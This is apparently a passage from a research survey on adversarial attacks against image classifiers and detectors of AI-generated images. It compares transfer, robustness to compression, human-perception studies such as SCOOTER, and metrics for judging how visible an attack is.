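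In *AdvAD*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) excluded unrestricted attacks from their purification tests because they consider robustness comparable only when perturbation budgets are close. The attackers' knowledge of the defence must also match. In the cAdv paper, one-cluster cAdv got through JPEG far more often than the gradient attack, but neither attacker had planned for compression. An adaptive PGD attack with a budget of only 4/255 reduced the accuracy of a JPEG-protected ResNet-50 to 5.19%. We could conclude little from comparing that result with cAdv's 52.3% success rate, because only the PGD attacker planned for JPEG.

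## Attacks on detectors of synthetic and manipulated images

A synthetic-image detector scores how likely an image is to be fake, regardless of what it depicts, and compares the score with a threshold. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent, because the only wrong label for a fake is "real".

The change of task also removes a weakness of semantic attacks, which is that the edit can change the correct label. A lime turned yellow may count as a lemon, but a generated face is still generated after an attacker gives it a smile. The attacker therefore doesn't have to preserve the content, and the tester doesn't need a panel to check the label. The same isn't true of a real photograph, because if someone rebuilds it with a diffusion model, "fake" is arguably the right answer. Semantic attacks therefore make sense mainly for passing fakes off as real.

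Detectors often depend on evidence that people can't see, such as the periodic patterns that a generator's upsampling layers can leave in an image's fine detail. JPEG compression and resizing damage that detail. Compression may remove an adversarial change and still leave an object recognisable to a classifier, but it may also remove the evidence of forgery that a detector needs.

Most of the tests below use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank real images as more suspicious than fakes.

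### Transfer depends on the detector's design

Carlini and Farid (2020) used small perturbations to lower one detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.0005 with full access to the detector, and to 0.22 with only a surrogate model. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to many detectors. Its dataset contains 216,000 adversarial images, made by perturbing 4,800 real images and 19,200 fakes from four text-to-image models. The attacks are norm-bounded, with L-infinity budgets of 8, 16 and 32 pixel levels.

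Each attack raises the average loss of seven detectors, so it tends to exploit weaknesses they share. Four are convolutional: CNN-F, Corvi, one that works on patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and one version of DRCT. The other three, UnivFD, RINE and a second version of DRCT, use features from the image-text model CLIP.

Eddoubi and colleagues define attack success as the relative drop in AUROC:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}}} .$$

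The drop is relative to the detector's starting score and isn't the share of images it gets wrong. A detector that starts at 0.98 and ends up guessing has dropped by 49%, so a larger drop means that its ranking has partly reversed.

With a single surrogate and a budget of 16 levels, attacks transferred mainly between detectors of the same type. Attacks made on CLIP-based detectors lowered the AUROC of other CLIP-based detectors by at least 77.6%, but lowered the AUROC of CNN-F and Corvi by at most 5.5%. Attacks made on CNN-F or Corvi lowered the AUROC of UnivFD and the CLIP version of DRCT by at most 9.9%, but had more effect on RINE.

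Attacking several detectors together overcame this barrier. Eddoubi and colleagues held out each detector in turn and used PGD to craft the attack against the other six. The held-out detector's AUROC fell by 54.7% to 97.6%, reaching values between 0.02 and 0.36. Random noise within the same limits lowered AUROC by at most 15.9% on average. Replacing PGD with CWA, an attack designed for ensembles, raised the average drop from 81.7% to 89.6%.

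These tests probably overstate transfer to an unfamiliar detector, because most of the excluded detectors were closely related to at least one of the other six. Eddoubi and colleagues also tested nine detectors that were not used to make the images. Four simple classifiers built on other pretrained networks lost 12.6% to 27.7% of their AUROC. Of five independently published detectors, three lost 20.0% to 24.9%, DDA lost 62.9% and OmniAID 81.1%.

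The four simple classifiers had the same training data as four of the seven surrogates, yet they were among the least affected, so similar design seems to matter more for transfer than shared training data. A detector with a small drop can still perform poorly. Effort, one of the published detectors, lost only 20.0%, falling from 0.70 to 0.56, which is not far from guessing.

Eddoubi and colleagues recommend using RAID to identify detectors that aren't robust. A detector that passes may still fail against an attack aimed at it directly. All seven surrogates fell to an AUROC of 0.05 or less under direct attack at 16 levels.

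They also tested two commercial services on 50 adversarial fakes. Sightengine's accuracy on fakes fell from 66% to zero and HIVE's from 60% to 44%. The sample is small, and both services missed at least a third of the fakes before any attack.

### Compression can weaken both the attack and the detector

The attacker in the RAID tests did not plan for compression or resizing. The next table shows how each operation affected the attack on the excluded detector at 16 levels. The figures are relative drops in AUROC (%), so a lower figure means a weaker attack.

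| Excluded detector | Type | No processing | JPEG, quality 75 | Shrunk to 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-based | Convolutional | 54.7 | 55.6 | 3.2 |
| CNN-F | Convolutional | 73.5 | 72.8 | 27.4 |
| DRCT (ConvNeXt) | Convolutional | 78.2 | 73.9 | 34.2 |
| Corvi | Convolutional | 87.0 | 83.2 | 60.9 |
| UnivFD | CLIP-based | 86.5 | 45.2 | 13.0 |
| RINE | CLIP-based | 94.3 | 67.2 | 52.5 |
| DRCT (CLIP) | CLIP-based | 97.6 | 55.3 | 4.4 |

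JPEG compression barely weakened the attack on the convolutional detectors but weakened it considerably on the CLIP-based ones. However, Eddoubi and colleagues measured each drop in detector performance relative to clean, uncompressed images, so JPEG itself could have caused part of the drop by damaging the evidence the detectors use.

Lost evidence can't explain most of the remaining drop, because a detector with no evidence should perform at chance, an AUROC of 0.5. The drops imply that after JPEG compression, the convolutional detectors had AUROCs of roughly 0.16 to 0.35. Two of the three CLIP-based detectors were also well below 0.5, and the third, UnivFD, was almost exactly at 0.5. So compression weakened the attack on the CLIP-based detectors without making them usable again. Compression helped more at a budget of 8 levels, where UnivFD recovered to about 0.72, compared with about 0.91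 on clean images.

Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again worked better than JPEG on every detector. The patch-based detector and the CLIP version of DRCT came within 5% of their clean AUROC. This is surprising, especially for a detector that judges tiny patches, because the resizing removes most of an image's detail. Corvi, which avoids early downsampling to keep fine detail, still lost 60.9%. A defender would have to test such an operation on each detector separately.

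Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, also found that compression only partly restores detector performance. Their norm-bounded attack, DuFIA, disrupts the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's decision. It identifies these features by averaging over darkened copies of the image and a copy with randomly altered frequencies, to avoid selecting features peculiar to the surrogate.

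The surrogate was UnivFD and the budget was 8 levels. The table shows RINE's accuracy, in per cent, on images from the CycleGAN dataset.

| Processing after the attack | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | DuFIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 48.5 | 29.9 | 23.5 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.7 | 73.6 | 40.5 | 30.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 90.0 | 74.9 | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 88.5 | 80.3 | 65.7 | 55.1 |
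| Strongest blur tested | 99.3 | 60.6 | 38.3 | 29.3 |
| Noise, 8/255 | 90.3 | 66.7 | 44.6 | 32.8 |
| Noise, 64/255 | 65.1 | 62.5 | 61.1 | 59.1 |

JPEG compression at quality 30 narrowed the detector's performance gap between unattacked and DuFIA images from 75.8 percentage points to 33.4. Heavy noise nearly closed the gap, but mainly by making the detector perform much worse on unattacked images. The strongest blur had a standard deviation of less than one pixel, so we can conclude little from its small effect about blurring as a defence.

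The surrogate and the target are both CLIP-based, which makes this an easy case for transfer. DuFIA's advantage over the older MI-FGSM was also small on most detectors in the wider tests. RINE's average accuracy across all the datasets was 37.7% under DuFIA and 38.6% under MI-FGSM. Only DRCT showed a large difference, with 37.6% under DuFIA and 51.7% under MI-FGSM.

A third kind of detector has no trained classifier to attack. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested three of these: AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD. Each passes the image through the encoder *E* and decoder *D* of a latent diffusion model and measures how much it changes. In its simplest form, the score is

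$$\Delta(x) = d\big(x, D(E(x))\big),$$

where *d* is LPIPS, the learned measure of image similarity. A model tends to reconstruct its own images more accurately than photographs, so a small error suggests a fake. A detector with several models' autoencoders uses the smallest error.

An attacker can evade such a detector just by making a fake harder to reconstruct. Perturbations of 3 or 4 pixel levels generally lowered AUROC to 0.5 or below. The same altered images worked against all three detectors, and images made against one model's autoencoder also worked against those of the other models. If the generator is open, the attacker already has the component that the detector depends on, so keeping the detector's code secret offers little protection.

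JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved detection of the attacked images, but stronger compression did not. Demchenko and colleagues explain that mild compression disrupts the perturbation, while further compression harms the detector more than the attack. They found a similar pattern with blur. The study used only 300 synthetic and 100 real images.

One of their results points to a possible defence. RDD has an optional second score, which measures how well the diffusion model can denoise the image's latent. This score performed close to chance on clean Midjourney images but became more informative as the attack grew stronger, probably because the perturbation moved images away from what the model had learned. It helped much less against the more effective of their two attacks, and an attacker who knew about the score could try to control it too.

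### Semantic edits and the StyleCLIP test sets

Much of the evidence on semantic attacks comes from test sets that Abdullah and colleagues published in 2024 with *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection in an Evolving Threat Landscape*. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) describe the attack in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*. The attacker adjusts the weights of a face generator instead of adding noise to its pictures. A text prompt such as "a smiling face" sets the content through StyleCLIP, while a surrogate detector guides the generator towards faces that the detector classifies as real.

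The original study tested eight detectors and measured how much recall (the share of fakes a detector catches) each one lost. The largest loss was 88.35%, for DCT, a detector that uses frequency statistics.

Shahjahan and colleagues then tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on a StyleCLIP-based set. Six had accuracies between 48.7% and 66.0%, while the best, D³, reached 81.9%. They attribute these results to the attack, but most of D³'s errors seem to come from unfamiliar images. D³ scored 80.8% on StyleCLIP images with no attack, and 78.8%, 81.3% and 85.9% on three sets labelled as adversarial.

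It is also unclear whether the set on which D³ scored 81.9% is adversarial, because the paper lists it separately from those three. The paper gives no results for the other six detectors on unattacked StyleCLIP images, so we can't tell how much of their poor accuracy the attack caused.

Shahjahan and colleagues improved D³ in three ways. They shuffled and rotated patches to break up the scene, added a branch that analyses the noise left after removing the image's content, and added statistics up to kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. They reasoned that the attack changes visible content and simple statistics, but the generator's upsampling layers still produce extreme values at certain frequencies.

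The improved detector reached 97.15% on the main StyleCLIP set and 91.2% to 94.8% on the three sets labelled adversarial. But its training data included unattacked StyleCLIP images, while the original D³ was tested with its published weights. This difference in training could explain part of the gain.

A version with statistics only up to the second order scored 79.0%, so the extra training images may explain little, if that version was also trained on them. The third-order version scored 79.6%, which would mean that kurtosis alone added nearly 18 percentage points. A gain that large from one statistic needs replication.

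The comparison is fairer for five older detectors, because Shahjahan and colleagues retrained them on StyleCLIP images, as in the original study. When the attack used a CLIP-based surrogate, adding the new statistics reduced DCT's loss of recall from 88.35% to 9.80% and CNN-F's from 70.85% to 15.03%. Patch-Forensics improved much less, and its loss of recall was still 58.60%.

An adaptive attacker can evade the improved DCT detector more often. In a preliminary experiment, Shahjahan and colleagues made the attack match the kurtosis of real images, which reduced the detector's recall by about 30%.

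JPEG compression at quality 75 barely changed the results on the main StyleCLIP set. The improved D³ had an average precision, another measure of ranking, of 0.9794 with compression and 0.9795 without. This shows that the detector tolerates compression, which its training included, but not that a successful semantic attack would survive compression.

### Both kinds of attack on one detector

D³ is also one of the five published detectors tested in RAID, where it is called DDD. Its AUROC fell from 0.89 on clean images to 0.71 at a budget of 8 levels, 0.67 at 16 and 0.57 at 32. The norm-bounded attack therefore clearly reduced D³'s performance, while the semantic attack had little effect on its accuracy.

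This comparison is weak evidence that norm-bounded attacks are stronger against detectors in general. The RAID attack used seven detectors as surrogates, three of them CLIP-based like D³, whereas each StyleCLIP attack used one surrogate built from a general vision model. The two tests also used different images and measures, and possibly different versions of D³.

On RAID, the improved D³ had an average precision of 0.8725, only slightly better than the original's 0.857. These scores are worse than they look because guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of fakes, which would be 0.80 if the test kept RAID's ratio of four fakes to every real image. A defence that worked well on semantic edits therefore gave little protection against norm-bounded attacks.

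Shahjahan and colleagues left RAID out of their main tests because they consider its images too degraded to be a serious threat. They cite its score of 0.026 on Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how far the features of fake images are from those of real ones, against 0.008 for a set from the original study. But that set came from Stable Diffusion, not from the StyleCLIP attack, so the comparison doesn't show that the adversarial faces looked better. Eddoubi and colleagues do acknowledge clearly measurable distortion at 16 and 32 levels.

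### A competition with unknown detectors

Competitions can test transfer better than most papers because the attacker doesn't choose the targets. In ImageCLEF 2026, teams submitted fake faces, and the organisers ran them through their own detectors and those of other participants. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, describe one team's entry of 1,002 images with norm-bounded perturbations crafted against 12 detectors.

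The images evaded the organisers' detectors 90% of the time and the participants' detectors 57.6% of the time. Before submitting the images, Kim and colleagues had tested them on five groups of detectors left out of the attack and measured evasion rates from 89.1% to 100%. These tests predicted the organisers' result well but greatly overestimated success against the participants' detectors. Kim and colleagues suggest that the organisers' detectors were similar in design to the ones used in the attack, which agrees with the RAID results.

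Neither official figure has a baseline for the same images without the attack, so some of the fakes might have passed anyway. The team's own entry for the detection task caught 88.2% of participants' fakes, but it correctly classified only 43.2% and 57.3% of two sets of real images. A detector that calls about half of all real photographs fake will catch many adversarial fakes, which would lower the attacker's evasion rate without making the detector useful.

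Defenders can learn from Kim and colleagues' failures. Their attack lost strength when a detector cropped the face before analysing it, although the effect varied widely between detectors. An early attempt with a smoother perturbation fooled frequency-based detectors but never the SRM detector, which they attribute to a lack of usable gradients through SRM. Smooth changes helped attacks on object classifiers get past DiffPure, but they may be a handicap against detectors that examine fine noise.

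### Flagging adversarial inputs with a filter

Kim and colleagues also tried to recognise attacked images without first deciding whether they were real or fake. They compared a detector's response to an image with its response to a filtered copy:

$$s(x) = \big| f(T(x)) - f(x) \big| .$$

Here *T* is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and *f* is the detector's output before conversion to a probability. Filtering should change the output more if the image contains a finely tuned perturbation.

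In a pilot with a simple detector, the average shift in raw output was 31.06 on attacked images and 0.85 on real ones. Calculating the shift from probabilities instead reduced the figure for attacked images to 0.30, because the probabilities were too close to 0 or 1 to show the change.

Of six detectors built on the same CLIP network, only Effort gave a strong signal for every source of attacked images. AUROC here measures how well the shift separates attacked images from unattacked ones.

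| Attacked images | Uncompressed | JPEG, quality 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The team's competition entry | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Other AI-generated images | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Faces with transferred expressions | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Effort had classified all 1,002 of the team's images as real, so a detector's output on filtered images can reveal an attack even when the attack fooled it every time. The 0.98 comes from the team's own images, so it is probably too high for other attackers.

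The method depends heavily on image quality. At JPEG quality 95, the AUROC was at least 0.85 for every source. For face swaps, it fell to 0.69 at quality 80 and 0.47 at quality 70, which is no better than guessing. Combining several filters helped at quality 80, but nothing tested worked at quality 70 or below. The method would therefore fail on many images online.

An earlier version, which compared eight detectors' responses to cropping, also failed because of compression. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 in a small test, but compressed real photographs produced almost the same responses as attacked images. On the competition's test images, its false-alarm rate was 87.2% where the estimated JPEG quality was below 50 and 6.7% where it was 90 or higher. Another method, based on the detector's internal features, perfectly separated 100 images of each kind but detected none of the team's 1,002 attacked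 images in the full test.

Kim and colleagues warn that an attack aimed at Effort might evade both its classification and the filter test. They tested only norm-bounded attacks. A semantic edit such as a new smile adds no fine perturbation for a median filter to remove, so the filter test would probably miss it even in an uncompressed image.

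## Human studies of whether altered images pass as real

When an object classifier gives a new answer for an edited photograph, that answer is wrong only if the original label still applies. A semantic attack can therefore be counted as a success when it has only made the picture unreadable or turned its subject into something else. This problem doesn't arise with detectors of fake images, because a fake is still fake after editing.

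Suppose a classifier mislabels 60 of 100 edited photographs, but people no longer see the original object in 20 of those 60. The attack truly fooled the classifier only 40 times, but researchers who didn't test the images on people would report a success rate of 60%. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Real Is Real?* that researchers who drop the norm limit can no longer assume that their changes go unnoticed, so they have to test them on people.

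In such a test, researchers can ask participants whether the image looks unmodified, whether it looks natural, or what it shows. The same image can get different results on these questions. A greyscale photograph of a dog has obviously been modified but still shows a dog. The lime turned yellow may look both natural and unmodified, but its original label no longer applies. The scene with the blue road looks unnatural but still shows a car.

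### The SCOOTER study

In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people whether images looked modified. The images came from three colour attacks (SAE, cAdv and Natural Color Fool) and three diffusion attacks (DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP). AdvPP samples images that are likely to both fool the classifier and keep the original's meaning.

Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255, so small pixel noise would rarely have fooled it. They started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that showed a single object, had no visible editing and were easy for the model to classify. The six attacks produced 6,924 successful adversarial examples from these photographs.

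Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, mixed together and shown one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The study used hidden attention checks to exclude careless raters and collected 34,600 ratings.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test doesn't show that two sets of images look alike. The equivalence test starts by assuming that the average ratings differ by more than a set tolerance, and an attack passes only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. They set the tolerance at 0.2 because, in simulated panels of 50 people, the average rating of real photographs varied by up to about that much by chance.

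The table gives the average ratings, along with the share of altered images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rated as modified.

| Attack | Success on the attacked model (%) | Rating, altered images | Rating, real photographs | Gap | Flagged by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7 |
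| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5 |

None of the six attacks was imperceptible. Even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the tolerance. Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove a difference, but the p-value for the upper limit rounded to 1.000 for every attack, so a test in the opposite direction would easily have confirmed that each gap was larger than 0.2.

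Each attack had different flaws that made its images look altered. Natural Color Fool often tinted the whole picture strongly, while cAdv left distinct patches of colour. DiffAttack made some textures unrealistically smooth and garbled written text. AdvPP was subtler, sharpening edges and deforming parts of the background. Participants who rated AdvPP or ACA images took longer than the others (about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19) and trusted the real photographs less. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is therefore a fairer measure than the rating of the altered images alone.

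ACA shows why studies need to test separately whether an altered image still matches its original label. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. Participants rarely had the original for comparison, and nobody asked them what the picture showed. ACA has the second-smallest gap in the table, but some of its successes may be images that no longer match their original labels.

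Fazlija and colleagues suggest that their images may look less natural than the samples in the original papers because the attacks had to change more to fool a robust model than an ordinary one. Another possible reason is that those papers showed their best examples. The choice of model probably matters less for Natural Color Fool, which applies a whole new palette whatever model it attacks.

### Are the more successful attacks easier to see?

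Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the model is not correlated with its visibility. In their figures, though, the more successful attacks are generally easier to spot, which suggests a possible trade-off. The rank correlation between success and gap is about 0.71, but with only six attacks this could be chance.

Within each attack, they also compared an image's rating with how many of four ordinary classifiers it fooled. The correlations were close to zero, from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Natural Color Fool images had fewer than two ratings each on average, and ratings that noisy would hide most relationships. A comparison within each attack also can't show whether attacks that make larger changes overall transfer better.

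A seventh study, with 50 more participants, tested the semantic attack by Liu and colleagues. The attack's gap was about 1.01, slightly smaller than AdvPP's but far outside the tolerance. Only 108 of the 2,966 images fooled the robust ResNet-50, although the attack had done well against adversarially trained models in its original tests. SCOOTER chose its photographs because the model classified them easily, which may explain much of the difference.

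### GPT-4o as a cheaper first check

A SCOOTER study costs about $293 per attack, whereas having GPT-4o rate 2,966 images on the same scale would cost about $4.90. GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively, so it raised few false alarms, and it flagged at least 88% of the images from four of the attacks.

GPT-4o did much worse on the two attacks that people also found most convincing. It gave AdvPP images an average score of 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people gave them −0.52. A researcher could reasonably use GPT-4o to reject an attack with obvious flaws before paying for a human panel, but not to show that an attack is imperceptible. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to check them against human ratings before relying on them.

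### What automatic measures miss

Most papers on semantic attacks support their claims about appearance with automatic scores. These scores measure different properties, and none of them identifies what the picture shows.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NIMA | Nothing; it predicts a quality rating from one image | Whether anyone changed the colours or the subject |
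| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure in matching patches of two images | Changes of hue that leave brightness alone |
| LPIPS | The activity that two images produce inside a neural network | Whether a large change still looks natural |
| FID | The feature statistics of two sets of images | What happened to any particular image |

Image-quality scores such as NIMA can be misleading here, because a picture with an unlikely red tint can still be sharp and well composed. Yuan and colleagues report a technical NIMA score of 4.939 for Natural Color Fool's images and 5.033 for clean ones, with aesthetic scores of 4.360 and 4.457. The attack came second among six colour attacks on both measures, but it had the lowest human rating of any attack in SCOOTER.

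SSIM has a different bias, which its formula makes clear. For two matching patches *a* and *b*, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab,

$$\operatorname{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2} .$$

The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel levels out of 255, keep the fractions stable. In a patch of sky with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, raising every pixel by 16 levels changes only the first fraction, and SSIM stays at about 0.99. Moving each pixel up or down by 16 levels at random cuts SSIM to about 0.21. Both changes are the same size in L-infinity and L2, so SSIM gives much higher scores to smooth changes, including most recolouring, than to noise of the same size.

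Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 of these paired measures, including SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR, with human ratings of individual images. For SAE, TOPIQ had the highest rank correlation, at 0.46. SSIM's was only 0.07, which is unsurprising because SAE changes hue and saturation. For the other five attacks, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.27. Sparse ratings can't fully explain these low correlations, because each AdvPP image had about ten ratings and the best correlation for those images was still only 0.10.

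They also combined eight measures of quality and fidelity into one score, which ranked Natural Color Fool first and ACA last, almost the reverse of the human ranking. One of the eight was a Fréchet distance, calculated like FID but with features from a newer network. This distance was 147 for Natural Color Fool and 1,865 for AdvPP.

Differences in sample size probably distorted that comparison. Fréchet distance tends to come out too high for small image sets, and AdvPP had 241 successful images while Natural Color Fool had about 2,700. The usual estimate of kernel distance doesn't have this bias, and by that measure SAE and AdvPP ranked first, which is closer to the human judgements. Natural Color Fool still ranked above both DiffAttack and ACA, so sample size explains only part of the disagreement.

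### Norm-bounded attacks are visible too

People may notice a change even when it stays within a budget of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues found that almost every transfer attack was more perceptible than PGD, as measured by PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID and a measure of colour difference. The attacks that transferred better also tended to be more visible. Trained generators, which produce repetitive patterns, scored especially badly on FID.

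This evidence comes from automatic measures. SCOOTER gives good reason to distrust them, although it rated no norm-bounded attacks. The overall pattern is more credible because five different measures agree. Zhao and colleagues mention one exception, RFA, which scored better than PGD on SSIM. SSIM's bias could explain this, since RFA's perturbations are smooth. Likewise, *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) found that C-GNC had the best SSIM and PSNR of seven attacks at 16/255, and attributes this to C-GNC's Gaussian smoothing.

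Such differences are possible because the L-infinity limit caps the largest change to any pixel value but not how many pixels reach that cap. Momentum's steadier steps can bring more pixel values close to the cap than I-FGSM does, which makes the L2 change larger under the same limit.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm* that several attacks transfer better partly because their L2 distances are 70% to 130% larger. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks on real vision services, reports that transfer closely follows the L2 norm and not the L-infinity norm. Raising the L2 norm while holding the L-infinity norm at 0.1 improved transfer. Some of the progress in norm-bounded transfer attacks has therefore come from changing the image more within the L-infinity limit, which also tends to make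 the change easier to see.

The trade-off has exceptions, since transfer can evidently improve without a larger change to the image. *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) averages several adversarial versions of the same image and reports better transfer and better PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID. Averaging cancels changes that differ between versions, and the L2 norm of the averaged change can't exceed the average L2 norm of the individual changes.

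*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) also notes that the finding by Zhao and colleagues comes from measurements at a fixed budget. An attack that looks worse at 16/255 might transfer as well as PGD at 8/255 and look better there. Comparing attacks at equal transfer could therefore rank their visibility differently.

### When a plausible picture is enough

Defenders of semantic attacks can reply that SCOOTER sets the wrong standard, because someone scrolling past a recoloured photograph may not care whether anyone has altered it. Yuan and colleagues require only that the altered image be natural in their formal statement of the problem.

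The reply is partly persuasive because SCOOTER's participants were told to count social-media filters, greyscale and unusual but consistent colouring as modifications. They also knew they were looking for altered images, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Many ordinary photographs online would be judged modified in such a test. SCOOTER's results do, however, refute the stronger claim, which Yuan and colleagues also make, that people cannot perceive the changes.

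A different test is needed if the attacker needs only a plausible picture. Raters would see each image on its own, without being told that it might be altered, and first say what it shows. Few people know all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so raters could choose from the original label, the model's wrong label and "neither". They would then say whether anything in the picture seems out of place.

The comparison set should be images that normally appear where the attacker wants to post, including filtered and edited ones. SCOOTER's equivalence test would still work, because its definition compares altered images with whatever collection the originals came from. If the attacker must replace a familiar picture, such as a company logo, raters should see the original beside the altered version.

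The plausibility test could change the ranking of the attacks. Natural Color Fool does not alter shapes or layout, so most of its pictures would probably keep their labels, and some might pass as heavily filtered photographs. ACA could do worse than its SCOOTER rating suggests, because raters would have to recognise the object.

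## How to compare attack success across threat models and defences

Success rates are hard to compare when one attack may change the image far more than another, whichever standard of appearance a study uses. Li and colleagues, who proposed a low-visibility attack called AdvAD, apply their rule about similar budgets to tests of both transfer and defences, and leave semantic attacks out of both. They list semantic and norm-bounded attacks together only when the attacker has the target model. Wang and colleagues instead ranked DiffAttack, a semantic attack, alongside norm-bounded attacks in their 2026 benchmark.

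The next table gives some of Li and colleagues' white-box results for ResNet-50, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower SSIM and higher LPIPS mean the altered image is less like the original.

| Attack | Success (%) | L-infinity | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS | Running time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAD | 99.7 | 0.010 | 1.06 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 2,201 |
| PGD | 98.6 | 0.031 | 8.17 | 0.883 | 0.0517 | 25 |
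| DiffAttack | 96.6 | 0.743 | 30.51 | 0.675 | 0.1130 | 34,954 |
| ACA | 89.8 | 0.839 | 52.42 | 0.566 | 0.3381 | 82,239 |
| Natural Color Fool | 89.9 | 0.783 | 75.16 | 0.637 | 0.3052 | 2,739 |

By L2 distance, Natural Color Fool's change is about 70 times the size of AdvAD's. If it also transferred better, we couldn't tell whether recolouring is a better strategy or whether any change of that size would work as well. This supports Li and colleagues' rule against comparing attacks with very different L2 distances. But semantic attacks are by definition not held to a small pixel budget, so the rule would permanently prevent this comparison, and pixel distance is a poor guide to what people notice. Li and colleagues also apply the rule loosely. One of their transfer comparisons pairs AdvAD, at an L2 distance of 1.06, with SSAH, at 2.65, though the mismatch favours SSAH.

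### Matching visibility

One remedy is to match attacks on human ratings. Testers would run each attack at several strengths, have people rate the images as in SCOOTER, and compare transfer at the strengths where the altered images are rated equally far below real photographs. This measures the right thing, but at SCOOTER's cost of about $293 per attack, rating six attacks at five strengths each would cost about $8,800. Some pairs of attacks may also have no match. Even the least visible attack in SCOOTER's main study was far from passing as unmodified, and a version subtle enough to pass might not fool any model. Testers also have to decide whether raters should look for signs of editing or for implausible content, because the two could lead to different matches.

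Matching attacks on a computed distance takes much less work. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 2026 benchmark, did this for two attacks on purifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. Their own attack, PGDTransfer, limits the change to each pixel value, while DiffBreak limits LPIPS. They set DiffBreak's limit to 0.0258, PGDTransfer's LPIPS distance. DiffBreak then succeeded 58.1% of the time on average, and PGDTransfer 80.4%. If 0.0258 was PGDTransfer's average distance, DiffBreak was held to a slightly tighter limit, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points.

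Matching attacks on a distance measure is much less safe across families, because the result depends on the measure. In the table above, Natural Color Fool makes a larger change than ACA by L2 distance, but a smaller one by SSIM and LPIPS. Matching the two on one measure would leave them mismatched on another, and SCOOTER found that such measures poorly match people's judgements of individual images. To reach an LPIPS distance of 0.0258, Natural Color Fool would also have to cut its distance about twelvefold, which might leave hardly any recolouring to test.

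The third remedy is to run each attack at many strengths and plot success against visibility. AdvAD is a good example because its number of steps works as a dial. The attacker adds a fixed noise pattern to the photograph and removes it again over *T* steps, as a diffusion model would, but without a network, since the attacker already knows the noise. Left alone, this returns the original photograph. At each step, however, the attacker shifts the noise slightly, by δₜ, to lower the surrogate's probability for the true class. The result is

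$$x' = x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t \delta_t , \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_T}{\alpha_T}} .$$

Here α_T is the diffusion coefficient at the noisiest step, as in the formulas for purification. Li and colleagues cap every value of δₜ at ξ√(α_T/(1 − α_T)). Multiplying that cap by the sum of the weights gives ξ, so no pixel value can change by more than ξ, which they set to 8/255. AdvAD is therefore a norm-bounded attack, even though it uses a diffusion process.

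The attack's updates shrink as the surrogate's probability for the true class approaches zero. With 1,000 small steps, the attack nearly stops once it has fooled the surrogate, so the change stays tiny but probably leaves little margin for fooling another model. With fewer steps, each update is coarser. Examples made on ResNet-50 fooled MobileNet-v2 18.3% of the time with 1,000 steps, 23.5% with 100 and 44.3% with ten, while the L2 distance rose from 1.06 to 1.97 and then 7.21.

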